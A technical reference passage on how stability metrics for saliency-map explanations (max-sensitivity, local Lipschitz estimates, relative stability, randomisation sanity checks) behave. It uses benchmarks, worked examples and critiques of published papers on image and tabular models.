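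Whether smoothing raises or lowers faithfulness scores can depend on the metric. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests MeTFA, a smoothing method that combines random sampling with a statistical test. For some explanation methods, MeTFA slightly lowered scores on traditional faithfulness metrics but significantly raised them on new metrics designed to be robust. In the more recent benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad was more stable than the plain gradient on all eight networks, but its faithfulness estimate was lower on six of them.

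### Nearly flat maps in recent tests

In the same August 2026 benchmark, Attention Rollout produced very stable but nearly flat maps on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Its max-sensitivity was 0.090, the lowest of 13 methods. Its sparseness was 0.126, on a scale where 0 means every pixel has the same score and values near 1 mean a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. The highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random pixel.

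Attention Rollout also had the lowest faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods on this network, −0.120. This estimate compares the scores in a map with the changes in output from hiding groups of pixels. A negative value means that hiding higher-scoring pixels tended to have less effect. The estimate is noisy. A test across the eight networks left out Attention Rollout, and the differences between the other methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction.

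Attention Rollout's maps are probably so even because multiplying the attention matrices across layers averages repeatedly, which tends to remove differences between patches. The method also ignores the class score, so a change in the prediction affects the map only if the attention weights change too.

RISE was the second most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.186, and its maps were even flatter, with a sparseness of 0.023. RISE averages over many random masks, so every pixel gets a score close to the overall average. Yet it had the best faithfulness estimate on this network, 0.089, so the small differences in a diffuse map can still carry information about the model.

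Flatness also changes what these scores mean. If the values in a map follow a bell curve, a sparseness of 0.126 gives a chance level of about 0.31 under map-norm scaling. Attention Rollout's score of 0.090 is well below that, but less impressive than it would be for a signed map, where the chance level is 1.41. For RISE, the chance level is only about 0.06, and its score of 0.186 is three times that (calculations made for this reference). If the benchmark used map-norm scaling, a change in the pattern alone would not explain RISE's score. The map's overall level probably changed too, since it rises and falls with the model's class score.

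Uninformative maps can score well even on a measure based on mathematical guarantees of stability. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) make 100 noisy copies of an image, compute a map for each and mark the top K% of pixels in each map as important. They certify a pixel if they can be statistically confident that it stays on the same side of the cutoff in more than 75% of noisy copies. A certified pixel's label in the smoothed map can't change under any alteration of the image with an L2 norm below 0.10. They measure a method's robustness by the share of pixels they can certify.

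Anani and colleagues computed the plain gradient and guided backpropagation at the final spatial layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and enlarged the results to the size of the image. Both methods gave almost constant, grid-like patterns. For most methods, the share of certified pixels fell as the required radius grew, but not for these two, which came out as the most robust at that layer. When the team combined four pictures of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the right one, the two methods did no better than chance.

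A faithfulness test did not expose the problem. Deleting the pixels certified as important steeply reduced the network's confidence in the correct class, as it should for a faithful map. The researchers suggest that deleting a grid pattern disrupts the image and so lowers confidence, even if the deleted pixels were not the relevant ones.

The share of certified pixels also depends heavily on K. Suppose a method chose its important pixels at random for each noisy copy. With K = 5, any pixel would be outside the top 5% in about 95% of the copies, so with enough copies every pixel would be certified as unimportant. With K = 50, almost none would be certified (calculation made for this reference). A high share therefore means little at a small K unless many of the pixels are certified as important.

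RISE did well on all three tests when Anani and colleagues applied it at the input layer. It had the highest share of certified pixels, its certified top 10% fell almost entirely on the right picture in the grid, and deleting its certified pixels sharply reduced the network's confidence. The plain gradient at the input layer had the opposite weakness to the grid-like maps. They could certify almost none of its pixels, but the few they did certify tended to fall on the right picture.

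## When edge-like maps score well

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses only the image, so its output is the same whether a network is trained or untrained. Slight noise leaves the edges in place, so the output changes only slightly. A stability score measures how much maps differ from each other, not how well they reflect the model, so it can't distinguish an edge map from a good explanation.

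Edge-like maps can also mislead people. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps from Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and found it "strikingly similar" to the maps from some explanation methods. An edge map traces the outlines of objects, so it often highlights parts that seem relevant to the class, and a viewer may take this as confirmation of what they already believed.

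### How stable an edge detector is

The simplest edge detector subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. Suppose that 5% of these differences are steps of 0.5, up or down, on a 0-to-1 scale, and the rest are zero. The map's mean square is then 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125. Uniform noise of radius r has a variance of r²/3 in each pixel, so it changes each difference by a mean square of 2r²/3. Under map-norm scaling, the score is

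√((2r²/3) / 0.0125) ≈ 7.3r

The table also gives results for other edges and for a horizontal Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that averages out some of the noise by comparing three pixels on the left with three on the right. The calculations were made for this reference and use long, straight edges for the Sobel filter.

| Edge detector | Edges in the image | Score at radius 0.02 | Score at radius 0.2 |
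|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pixel difference | 5% of pixels, height 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Two-pixel difference | 20% of pixels, height 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Two-pixel difference | 5% of pixels, height 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Horizontal Sobel filter | 5% of pixels, height 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Two unrelated signed maps score about 1.41, so in the first row the edge detector looks very stable at Captum's default radius of 0.02 and slightly worse than chance at Quantus' default of 0.2. The score can be worse than chance because strong noise adds false edges all over the map. On standardised pixels, a radius of 0.2 is only about 0.045 on the original scale, and the score falls to 0.33. An edge detector also scores well on crisp, high-contrast pictures and badly on faint ones, although it uses no information about the model in either case.

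Searching for the worst perturbation would raise the edge detector's score relatively little. The most damaging pattern alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by r, so every difference between neighbours changes by 2r. At radius 0.02, this raises the score from 0.15 to 0.36, a factor of about 2.4 (calculation made for this reference). Huang and colleagues' genetic algorithm increased max-sensitivity by up to 17 times for maps of real networks. A stronger search can therefore make an edge detector look better by comparison.

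### Explanation methods that behave like edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to find explanation methods whose maps don't depend on the model. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and compared the new map with the original. They started at the output layer and worked down, in 17 stages for Inception v3. In the second, they trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

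The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised. For example, it gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray and for one with completely random weights.

With Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the maps stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

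To explain why a network's gradient can show edges, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, followed by a ReLU at each position and then a sum. A pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the gradient.

However, such a map can be much less stable than an edge detector's. One example uses the two-pixel difference instead of the 3-by-3 filter, on the image from the first row of the table, with equal numbers of steps up and down. In the flat areas every difference is exactly zero, so the slightest noise switches about half of the ReLUs and changes the gradient there from 0 to a scatter of 1s and −1s. The score is about 3.6 at any radius up to 0.2, while the edge detector's score shrinks to zero with the radius (calculation made for this reference).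 The effect would be weaker in photographs, which have few perfectly flat areas.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation shows the image. They start with a convolutional network with random weights and one hidden layer. The filters that respond to an image patch partly resemble it, so their average points in the same direction as the patch. The plain gradient weights these filters by both positive and negative numbers, which cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive numbers, so the filters add up to a copy of the patch. With enough filters, the map approximates the whole image, whatever class it is supposed to explain.

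Their formula also suggests that guided backpropagation in that simple network would be very unstable on a black background. The average of the responding filters has the same length for a dim patch as for a bright one. A black patch therefore contributes nothing, but after the slightest noise it contributes as strongly as any other patch (calculation made for this reference).

In a trained network, the convolutional filters block many patches, especially those without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. With random weights, the map reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat, but with trained weights much of the background disappeared. Randomising only the final dense layers had almost no effect on the map. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the convolutional weights,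 which qualifies Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that it is independent of the model.

Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda so that it looked the same but VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain-gradient map changed considerably, while the guided-backpropagation map barely changed. Guided backpropagation would get the better stability score, even though its map did not reflect the change in the network's decision. This is only one image, and they computed each map for the highest-scoring class, so some of the change in the plain-gradient map may come from explaining a different class.

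### Scores for guided backpropagation

Yeh and colleagues found little difference in stability between guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. If copying the image guaranteed a good score, guided backpropagation should have been much more stable. But most of their maps were multiplied by the image, so those results compare guided backpropagation times the image with Input×Gradient.

| Dataset and maps | Max-sensitivity with the gradient | Max-sensitivity with guided backpropagation |
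|---|---|---|
| MNIST, not multiplied by the image | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MNIST, multiplied by the image | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied by the image | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| ImageNet, multiplied by the image | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| ImageNet, multiplied by the image and smoothed | 0.59 | 0.41 |

With 50 images per dataset, most of these differences are too small to mean much. The clearest advantage for guided backpropagation appears after SmoothGrad.

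Mehrpanah and colleagues' 2026 test on Imagenette favoured guided backpropagation more strongly, under both random noise and their gradient search. They explained log-probabilities instead of raw class scores and used a different network, so it isn't clear which difference between the experiments matters.

### Scores for Input×Gradient

Multiplying a gradient by the image puts the image's structure into the map, but under map-norm scaling this does not by itself improve the score. Suppose the gradients for two nearly identical images are unrelated and their values are normally distributed. The plain gradient then scores 1.41 if the map keeps its signs and 0.85 if it uses absolute values. Input×Gradient gets the same scores, because multiplying by the image scales the change in the map and the norm of the original map by the same factor (calculated for this reference). Multiplication helps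 only if the gradient is more stable where the image has large pixel values.

That may be what happened on MNIST, where Yeh and colleagues found Input×Gradient more stable than the plain gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes most of it over the black background and leaves mainly the strokes of the digit.

On photographs, Nishankar and colleagues found the opposite. In their August 2026 benchmark, Input×Gradient was less stable than the plain gradient on all eight architectures, with max-sensitivity 12% to 22% higher. Input×Gradient scored 0.905 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.770 for the plain gradient, and 3.291 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 2.692. The benchmark used only three perturbed copies per image, but it covered 1,000 images. Before scoring, the researchers took absolute values and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1.

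An earlier benchmark supports the argument about edge-like maps. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ranked 17 explanation methods on images, combining results from three datasets and three architectures.

| Explanation method | Rank on the local Lipschitz estimate | Rank on max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 5 |
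| DeepLIFT | 3 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4 | 3 |
| Input×Gradient | 5 | 4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 6 | 6 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 |

Guided backpropagation, Input×Gradient and four methods closely related to Input×Gradient took the top six places on both scores. But Expected Gradients, a related method that averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, came only ninth and seventh.

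Scaling might explain this result better than edges do. Five of those six methods also had the most concentrated maps of all 17, according to the benchmark's complexity scores. A concentrated map has most of its values near zero, which lowers any score that doesn't divide by the map's own norm. For example, two unrelated 224-by-224 maps with 5% of pixels at 1 and the rest at 0 are 69 apart, whereas two with half of their pixels at 1 are 158 apart (calculated for this reference). Three relative stability scores in the same benchmark (a type explained in the next section) reverse the order, all ranking the plain gradient third and Input×Gradient fourteenth.

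### Scoring a Sobel filter directly

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared nine explanation methods with three dummy methods that ignore the model: a Sobel filter, a fixed Gaussian blob in the centre of the image and a new random map each time. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50. Each stability score used ten random perturbations per image.

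The Sobel filter ranked among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate but poorly on max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity. Stassin and colleagues had expected it to rank poorly, because noise creates new edges for the filter to detect. They conclude that max-sensitivity or average-sensitivity is a better choice than the Lipschitz estimate.

The disagreement probably comes from how each score scales the maps or from the type and size of the noise. The Lipschitz formula is probably not the cause, because under random noise it differs from max-sensitivity by a nearly constant factor. With other settings, max-sensitivity could also rank a Sobel filter highly, as the score of 0.06 in the first table suggests.

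The blob never changes, so it got the best possible score on both max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity. So no single stability score was enough to rule out all of the dummies.

Faithfulness scores did not reliably rule them out either. No faithfulness score that Stassin and colleagues tested consistently ranked all three dummies poorly across the networks and datasets. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation also scored better than the gradient on Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure (0.15 against 0.25, where lower is better), with both maps multiplied by the image.

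### Adding a randomisation test

A more direct check is to change the model and keep the image fixed. Researchers still use this check on newer models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a transformer designed to be interpretable. Combining weight randomisation with a stability score separates dummy maps, which ignore the model, from maps that respond to it.

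| Kind of map | Change when noise alters the image | Change when weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blob | None | None |
| Edge detector | Small at a small radius | None |
| New random map each time | Large | Large |
| Stable map that depends on the model | Small | Large |

Stassin and colleagues' results match the second column of changes. Their randomisation score gave the Sobel filter and the blob poor ranks, but it gave the random map an undeservedly good one because a random map changes whether or not the model does. The noise floor should therefore be measured here too for explanation methods that use random samples.

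The change in a map caused by input noise is easiest to compare with the change caused by randomising the weights if both use the same norm, scaling and processing. If noise changes a map by 0.15 and randomising the weights changes it by 0.05, the map depends more on small details of the image than on what the network learned. The class being explained should also stay fixed, and it is best to repeat the test with several sets of random weights.

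Taking absolute values can decide the result. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps. The correlations were all between 0.10 and 0.18 when the maps kept their signs, but absolute values raised them to between 0.57 and 0.62 for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and the smoothed versions of both. For Square, their explanation designed for low infidelity, the correlation using absolute values was only 0.28, though sampling noise may account for part of that.

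A dark background can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black and the rest are equally bright. Multiplying the image by each of two unrelated random gradients gives two maps. Their rank correlation is zero with signs kept but about 0.98 with absolute values, because the black pixels then tie for the lowest rank in both maps (calculation made for this reference). Comparing only the non-black pixels is more informative for such images.

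The maps can be similar without the explanation method being at fault. If the task is to explain how a digit differs from a black image, only the strokes can contribute, whatever the network's weights are, so two correct maps would highlight the same pixels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue more broadly that the tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose confound their results. They use simple custom tasks to show that some of the conclusions may reflect the original tasks more than the explanation methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises tests that randomise the network from the output layer down.

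Some uninformative maps would pass both tests. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator, draw one map and return it for every image. This map would be perfectly stable, because noise in the image would never change it. It would also pass the randomisation test, because new weights would produce a completely different map. But its scores would be unrelated to which pixels mattered.

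## Allowing for changes in the model's output

A faithful map should change when the model starts to rely on different evidence. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that the local Lipschitz estimate implicitly assumes that the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity rely on the same assumption. If the model behaves differently on similar inputs, a low score may mean that the map failed to reflect the difference.

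Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, likewise call explanations with a very small Lipschitz ratio "not responsive enough". Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues cite that work for the claim that the ideal ratio is close to 1. That target can't be right for every model, because the correct ratio for the plain gradient of a linear model is 0.

### A case at the decision boundary

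Suppose a model decides loan applications from two features, income and repayment record, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Income above 0.5 counts in the applicant's favour, and a record below 0.5 counts against them:

log odds of approval = ReLU(income − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − record)

An applicant at (0.51, 0.51) has log odds of 0.01, so the model approves the loan. Slightly more income would raise the log odds but a slightly better record would not, so the plain-gradient map is (1, 0). An applicant at (0.49, 0.49) has log odds of −0.01, so the model refuses the loan. For this applicant, only the record affects the log odds, so the map is (0, 1).

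The map changed by 1.41, although neither feature moved by more than 0.02. Two unrelated signed maps would get the same score under map-norm scaling, yet both of these maps describe the model exactly. A method that returned (0.5, 0.5) for both applicants would get a perfect stability score, but its map would be wrong for each of them (calculations made for this reference). Keeping the explained output fixed doesn't help, because both maps already explain the same output, the log odds of approval.

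The model can also reach the same decision through a different computation. An applicant at (0.52, 0.49) has log odds of 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, the same as the first applicant, but the gradient there is (1, 1). Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues found something similar in a small trained network. Every perturbed copy of an input kept the same predicted class, but some copies produced hidden-layer outputs that were far from the original's and close to those of the other class.

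### Discarding perturbations that change the prediction

The mildest response is to count only perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. Quantus' PyPI description defines robustness on the assumption that the model's output "approximately stayed the same", and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for multimodal models, sets a similar condition. But for max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity, Quantus checks the prediction only if the user turns on the `return_nan_when_prediction_changes` option.

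A Quantus tutorial applies the option to Integrated Gradients maps of 32 photographs, perturbing each photograph 20 times. It shows the average-sensitivity scores of 20 of the photographs. With the option on, 8 of these scores become "not a number", and the other 12 are almost identical to their unfiltered values. A single changed prediction therefore seems to void a photograph's whole score, instead of removing only that perturbation.

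This makes the result depend on the number of samples. If each perturbation has a 2% chance of changing the prediction, an image has a 67% chance of keeping its score with 20 samples, but a 1.8% chance with Quantus' default of 200 (calculated for this reference).

The option can also bias the average. In the tutorial, the six lowest unfiltered scores all belonged to photographs that the option discarded, so the mean rose from 0.0064 to 0.0074 (calculations made for this reference). This is possibly because Integrated Gradients produces maps with small values when the class score is low, and those values change by small amounts. The example is weak evidence about properly prepared images, because the code passes pixels from 0 to 255 to a network designed for values from −1 to 1. With other data, the option could lower the mean, since it removes images near decision boundaries, where maps may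 change most.

Comparing models raises a further problem, because different images are excluded for each model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compares maps of chest X-rays before and after the last stage of training. It keeps only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three of its networks classified correctly at both stages. This means every network is tested on the same images, but the difficult ones are left out.

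MindSpore's code is meant to redraw the noise, up to three times, until the output probabilities change by no more than 0.1. But it runs the network on the original image instead of the noisy one, so the noise doesn't affect the check.

Even a filter that works would keep the applicant at (0.52, 0.49), whose prediction is the same but whose correct map is different.

### Dividing by the change in the model

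Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues keep the filter and also divide the change in the map by another change. They define three scores:

relative input stability = max ‖(Φ(y) − Φ(x)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖(y − x) / x‖

relative representation stability = max ‖(Φ(y) − Φ(x)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖(R(y) − R(x)) / R(x)‖

relative output stability = max ‖(Φ(y) − Φ(x)) / Φ(x)‖ / ‖h(y) − h(x)‖

R is the output of a hidden layer, and h is the list of raw class scores. The divisions inside the norms are entry by entry, so the numerator measures the percentage change in each map score. Each maximum is taken over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable map. A small minimum value, 0.000001 by default in Quantus, keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

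Suppose the input changes from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2), a relative change of 0.1, and the map changes from (2, 4) to (3, 4). The map's entries change by 50% and 0%, so the numerator is 0.5. The table compares two models that produce these same maps (calculations made for this reference).

| | Model that reacts strongly | Model that barely reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | (1, 4) to (2, 4) | (1, 4) to (1.05, 4) |
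| Class scores | (3, 1) to (2.4, 1.8) | (3, 1) to (2.98, 1) |
| Relative input stability | 5 | 5 |
| Relative representation stability | 0.5 | 10 |
| Relative output stability | 0.5 | 25 |

The last two scores allow for a change in the map if the model's output changed too. However, a map that never changes still gets a perfect score of zero on all three, even when it should have changed.

The division also does little to separate explanation methods. For a single perturbation of an image, the denominator is the same for every method, so all three scores rank the methods in the same order. With several perturbations, the order can differ only because the maximum or the average weights the perturbations differently. This fits the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, where all three scores placed Input×Gradient far below the plain gradient.

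The percentage changes in the numerator probably explain why Input×Gradient did so badly there. If a map changes from (10, 0.001) to (10, 0.101), dividing the change by the map's norm gives 0.01, but dividing the second value's change by its original value gives 100 (calculation made for this reference). Maps with many values near zero are affected most. If a value is exactly zero, as in the loan model's map of (1, 0), the percentage is undefined. Black pixels coded as 0 cause the same problem in the denominator of relative input stability.

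Relative output stability also depends on the scale of the model's class scores. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles the change in the class scores but does not affect the percentage changes in a plain-gradient map, so relative output stability halves.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues also derive upper bounds that link the scores. In one, relative input stability is less than relative representation stability multiplied by L₁‖R(x)‖ / ‖x‖, where L₁ is the first layer's Lipschitz constant. Their proof replaces the norm of entry-by-entry ratios with a ratio of norms, which isn't generally valid. For example, if x = (1, 1.01), y = (1.01, 1) and the layer rotates its input clockwise by 45 degrees, the multiplier is 1, but relative input stability is about 140 times relative representation stability (calculation made for this reference). None of the scores in their experiments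 violated the bound.

Those experiments used tabular data on credit, bail and income, with 50 perturbations for each of 100 people. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output scores, by 12.7% on average. Smoothing kept its advantage after allowing for the model's behaviour, as the shared denominator would suggest.

### Redefining similar inputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, go further and change which inputs count as similar. They argue that a score for an explanation method should not depend on how well someone trained the model. They call y similar to x if it meets two conditions:

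|F(y) − F(x)| ≤ δ and ‖y − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

F is the raw score for the class that the model predicts for x. The metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the mean L2 change in the map over similar inputs. It is average-sensitivity with a different choice of neighbours.

Random noise is a poor way to find these neighbours. For one image, uniform noise of up to 0.05 changed the predicted class in about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 did so in 85%. Kiourti and colleagues instead train a generative adversarial network (GAN) for each image. One network in the GAN generates images, and the other learns to distinguish them from about 1,500 identical copies of the original. Extra terms in the training objective control the class score and keep the prediction the same. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

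The GAN follows the definition only loosely. It sets no explicit limit ρ, and the generated images shown in the paper use δ = 5. If one class score falls by 5 and the others stay the same, a probability of 0.999 drops to 0.87 (calculated for this reference), and many people would not call those outputs similar. As printed, the training objective also reverses the definition by penalising images whose class score falls by less than δ but not those whose score falls by more.

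For each dataset, Kiourti and colleagues trained one network well and another for only one or two passes through the data. They then compared OSR with Bhatt and colleagues' version of sensitivity, which uses nearby images from the dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained | Example of a changed rank under sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | about 69% | SmoothGrad rose from second to first |
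| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated Gradients rose from last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided backpropagation fell from third to last |

OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that it measures the explanation method and not the quality of the training.

But the order of the methods may stay the same across networks simply because OSR uses unscaled distances, so methods with large map values will tend to rank last on every network. A method that produced the same blob for every input would always rank first. Similar outputs also don't guarantee that the model behaves similarly. For example, the applicants at (0.51, 0.51) and (0.52, 0.49) have identical log odds but need different maps.

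The comparison also included Hsieh and colleagues' robustness-S_r, the smallest change to a chosen set of features that alters the prediction. It differed greatly between well-trained and badly trained networks, which is unsurprising because it measures how the model responds to changes in those features, not how much the saliency map changes.

SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but scored lowest on faithfulness, below the less robust Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient. A robustness score that allows for changes in the model's output can therefore still rank smooth maps above more faithful ones.

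### How the model's smoothness affects its maps

Some of a map's stability comes from the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that work by removing features. It describes the model by its probabilistic Lipschitzness, which is the probability that the model's outputs for two data points within distance r of each other differ by at most L times the distance between them. Astuteness is the corresponding probability for maps, with a constant λ in place of L.

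Occlusion shows how a map's stability depends on the model's. Each map score is the model's output with a feature present minus its output with the feature hidden. If moving the input by a distance t changes each output by at most Lt, the score changes by at most 2Lt. For a map of d features, the L2 norm of the change is then at most 2√d × Lt, so the map changes by at most λt, with λ = 2√d × L. SHAP has the same constant, and RISE's is half as large because RISE averages outputs without subtracting them.

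For a 224-by-224 colour image with one score per value, λ is 776 times L (calculated for this reference), so the guarantee is very loose. It also doesn't predict which method will be more stable, since RISE has the smallest constant but was consistently the least astute of the three methods tested.

Their experiments still support the general claim. They trained a four-layer network with strong, weak or no limits on its Lipschitz constant, and stronger limits made the maps more astute for all three methods. But the inputs in their tests of the guarantee weren't very close together, because they set r to the median distance between training points, which counts half of all pairs as close.

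The plain gradient can be unstable even when the model's output changes gradually. For example, ReLU(x − 1) has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1. For SmoothGrad, however, the bound from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee for a model with smaller gradients.

*Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2024) extends astuteness to Integrated Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. The paper's λ for SmoothGrad is 2L divided by the smallest distance between any two data points. This only restates the fact that two gradients of norm at most L differ by at most 2L.

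They also propose normalised astuteness, which removes the need to choose λ. They raise λ until astuteness reaches 1, rescale the λ axis so that this value equals 1, and take the area under the curve of astuteness against λ. A larger area is supposed to mean a more stable method, but one very unstable pair of inputs can improve the score. If 99 pairs have a Lipschitz ratio of 1 and the worst pair has a ratio of 2, the area is about 0.50. If the worst pair's ratio rises to 100, the area rises to about 0.98 (calculations made for this reference).

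Lipschitz constants are hard to compute, so Simpson and colleagues suggest the stable rank as a quick substitute. They collect a layer's outputs for all the training points in a matrix, then divide the matrix's Frobenius norm by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The usual definition squares this ratio. They expect a higher stable rank to mean less stable saliency maps.

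The evidence is mixed. On a simple two-feature problem, a network with a stable rank of 1.15 had more stable maps than one with 1.68, as expected. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the two stable ranks were 1.2935 and 1.2969, too close to provide much evidence. On MNIST, the four-layer network had a lower stable rank than the two-layer one (2.52 against 2.91), but its Integrated Gradients maps had worse normalised astuteness (0.68 against 0.72). There is also a general reason to doubt stable rank as a substitute for the Lipschitz constant, because doubling all the outputs of a layer doubles its Lipschitz constant but leaves its stable rank unchanged.

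### Separating the model from the explanation method

A plain-gradient map is the model's exact derivative, so its stability score is almost entirely a measure of the model. Comparing these scores for two networks shows which has the steadier gradient, but not whether the plain gradient is a good explanation method.

For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature's values into bins before fitting its linear model. Khan and colleagues point out that two nearly identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may then get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

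Rerunning a method on an unchanged input, as when measuring the noise floor, isolates the method's randomness. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, do this 50 times for each of 50 inputs. They estimate the distribution of each feature's score and measure the separation between two features' distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If two features' scores follow bell curves whose means are two standard deviations apart, their separation is 0.81 (calculation made for this reference). They then count how many of the top features are clearly separated from one another.

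SHAP generally had a better count than LIME. But the count also depends on the model, because two features that matter equally will overlap even if the method adds little noise. Deterministic methods such as the plain gradient have no randomness to measure, so this test can't show whether their maps are stable under changes to the input.

Most stability scores reflect both the model and the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting argue that stability belongs to the two together, so a claim about a model's stability should name the method. The model's influence can also be useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls for metrics that help people find the models with the best explanations, and a score used for that purpose should measure differences between models.

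### The case for the plain scores

Max-sensitivity, average-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate can be computed from inputs and maps alone. A hospital that uses a model through an outside service may have no access to the model's hidden layers or raw class scores, so it can't compute relative representation stability and usually can't compute relative output stability. It can still submit two nearly identical scans and compare the maps.

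The plain scores also match what the user sees. Suppose the doctor in the biopsy example repeats a scan and gets the same diagnosis with a different region highlighted. Both maps may be faithful, and the network's hidden activations may have changed enough to explain the difference, but the doctor still doesn't know where to take the biopsy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that, for such users, an explanation may need to be more robust than the model.

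Dividing by the change in the output can hide a fragile model, because a large change in the output lowers the score. Filtering by prediction would remove the refused loan applicant, even though it is useful to know that a decision flips when two features change by 0.02. Reporting three separate numbers is more informative: the plain score, the share of perturbations that changed the prediction, and the typical change in the class score.

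## Testing the scores on cases with known answers

Software that scores stability may fail to calculate the intended change in the map, or it may calculate that change correctly and still favour a worse explanation. Users can catch the first fault by testing the software on maps whose scores they already know. The second is much harder to catch because nobody knows the true explanation of a neural network's decision.

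Researchers can check a model's predictions against labels, but they have no correct maps to check its saliency maps against. Since a score is calculated from those maps, they can't verify the score either. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

Artificial pictures only partly solve the problem. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, drew simple shapes on textured backgrounds and computed each picture's label from the number of shapes of each kind, so they know which parts of the picture a network should use. But a network may learn to rely on something else, and Hedström and colleagues warn that answers built into the data this way may not match how the model actually reasons. A decision tree avoids this problem because anyone can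 read off which pixels it used.

### A decision tree and random maps

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) first used a decision tree to test faithfulness scores in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. Each of the 16,384 pixels in a 128-by-128 image is a separate feature. The tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The map gives each pixel on that path a value based on how well its comparison sorted the training images, and gives every other pixel zero. Such a map should get a perfect faithfulness score, but even the best of the four scores they tested was 30% off.

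In December 2024 the team applied the idea to stability, in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*. They began with saliency maps from a decision tree, where all images that follow the same path get the same map. Noise too slight to change the path doesn't change the map, so the correct score is 0. Max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity were both 0.000.

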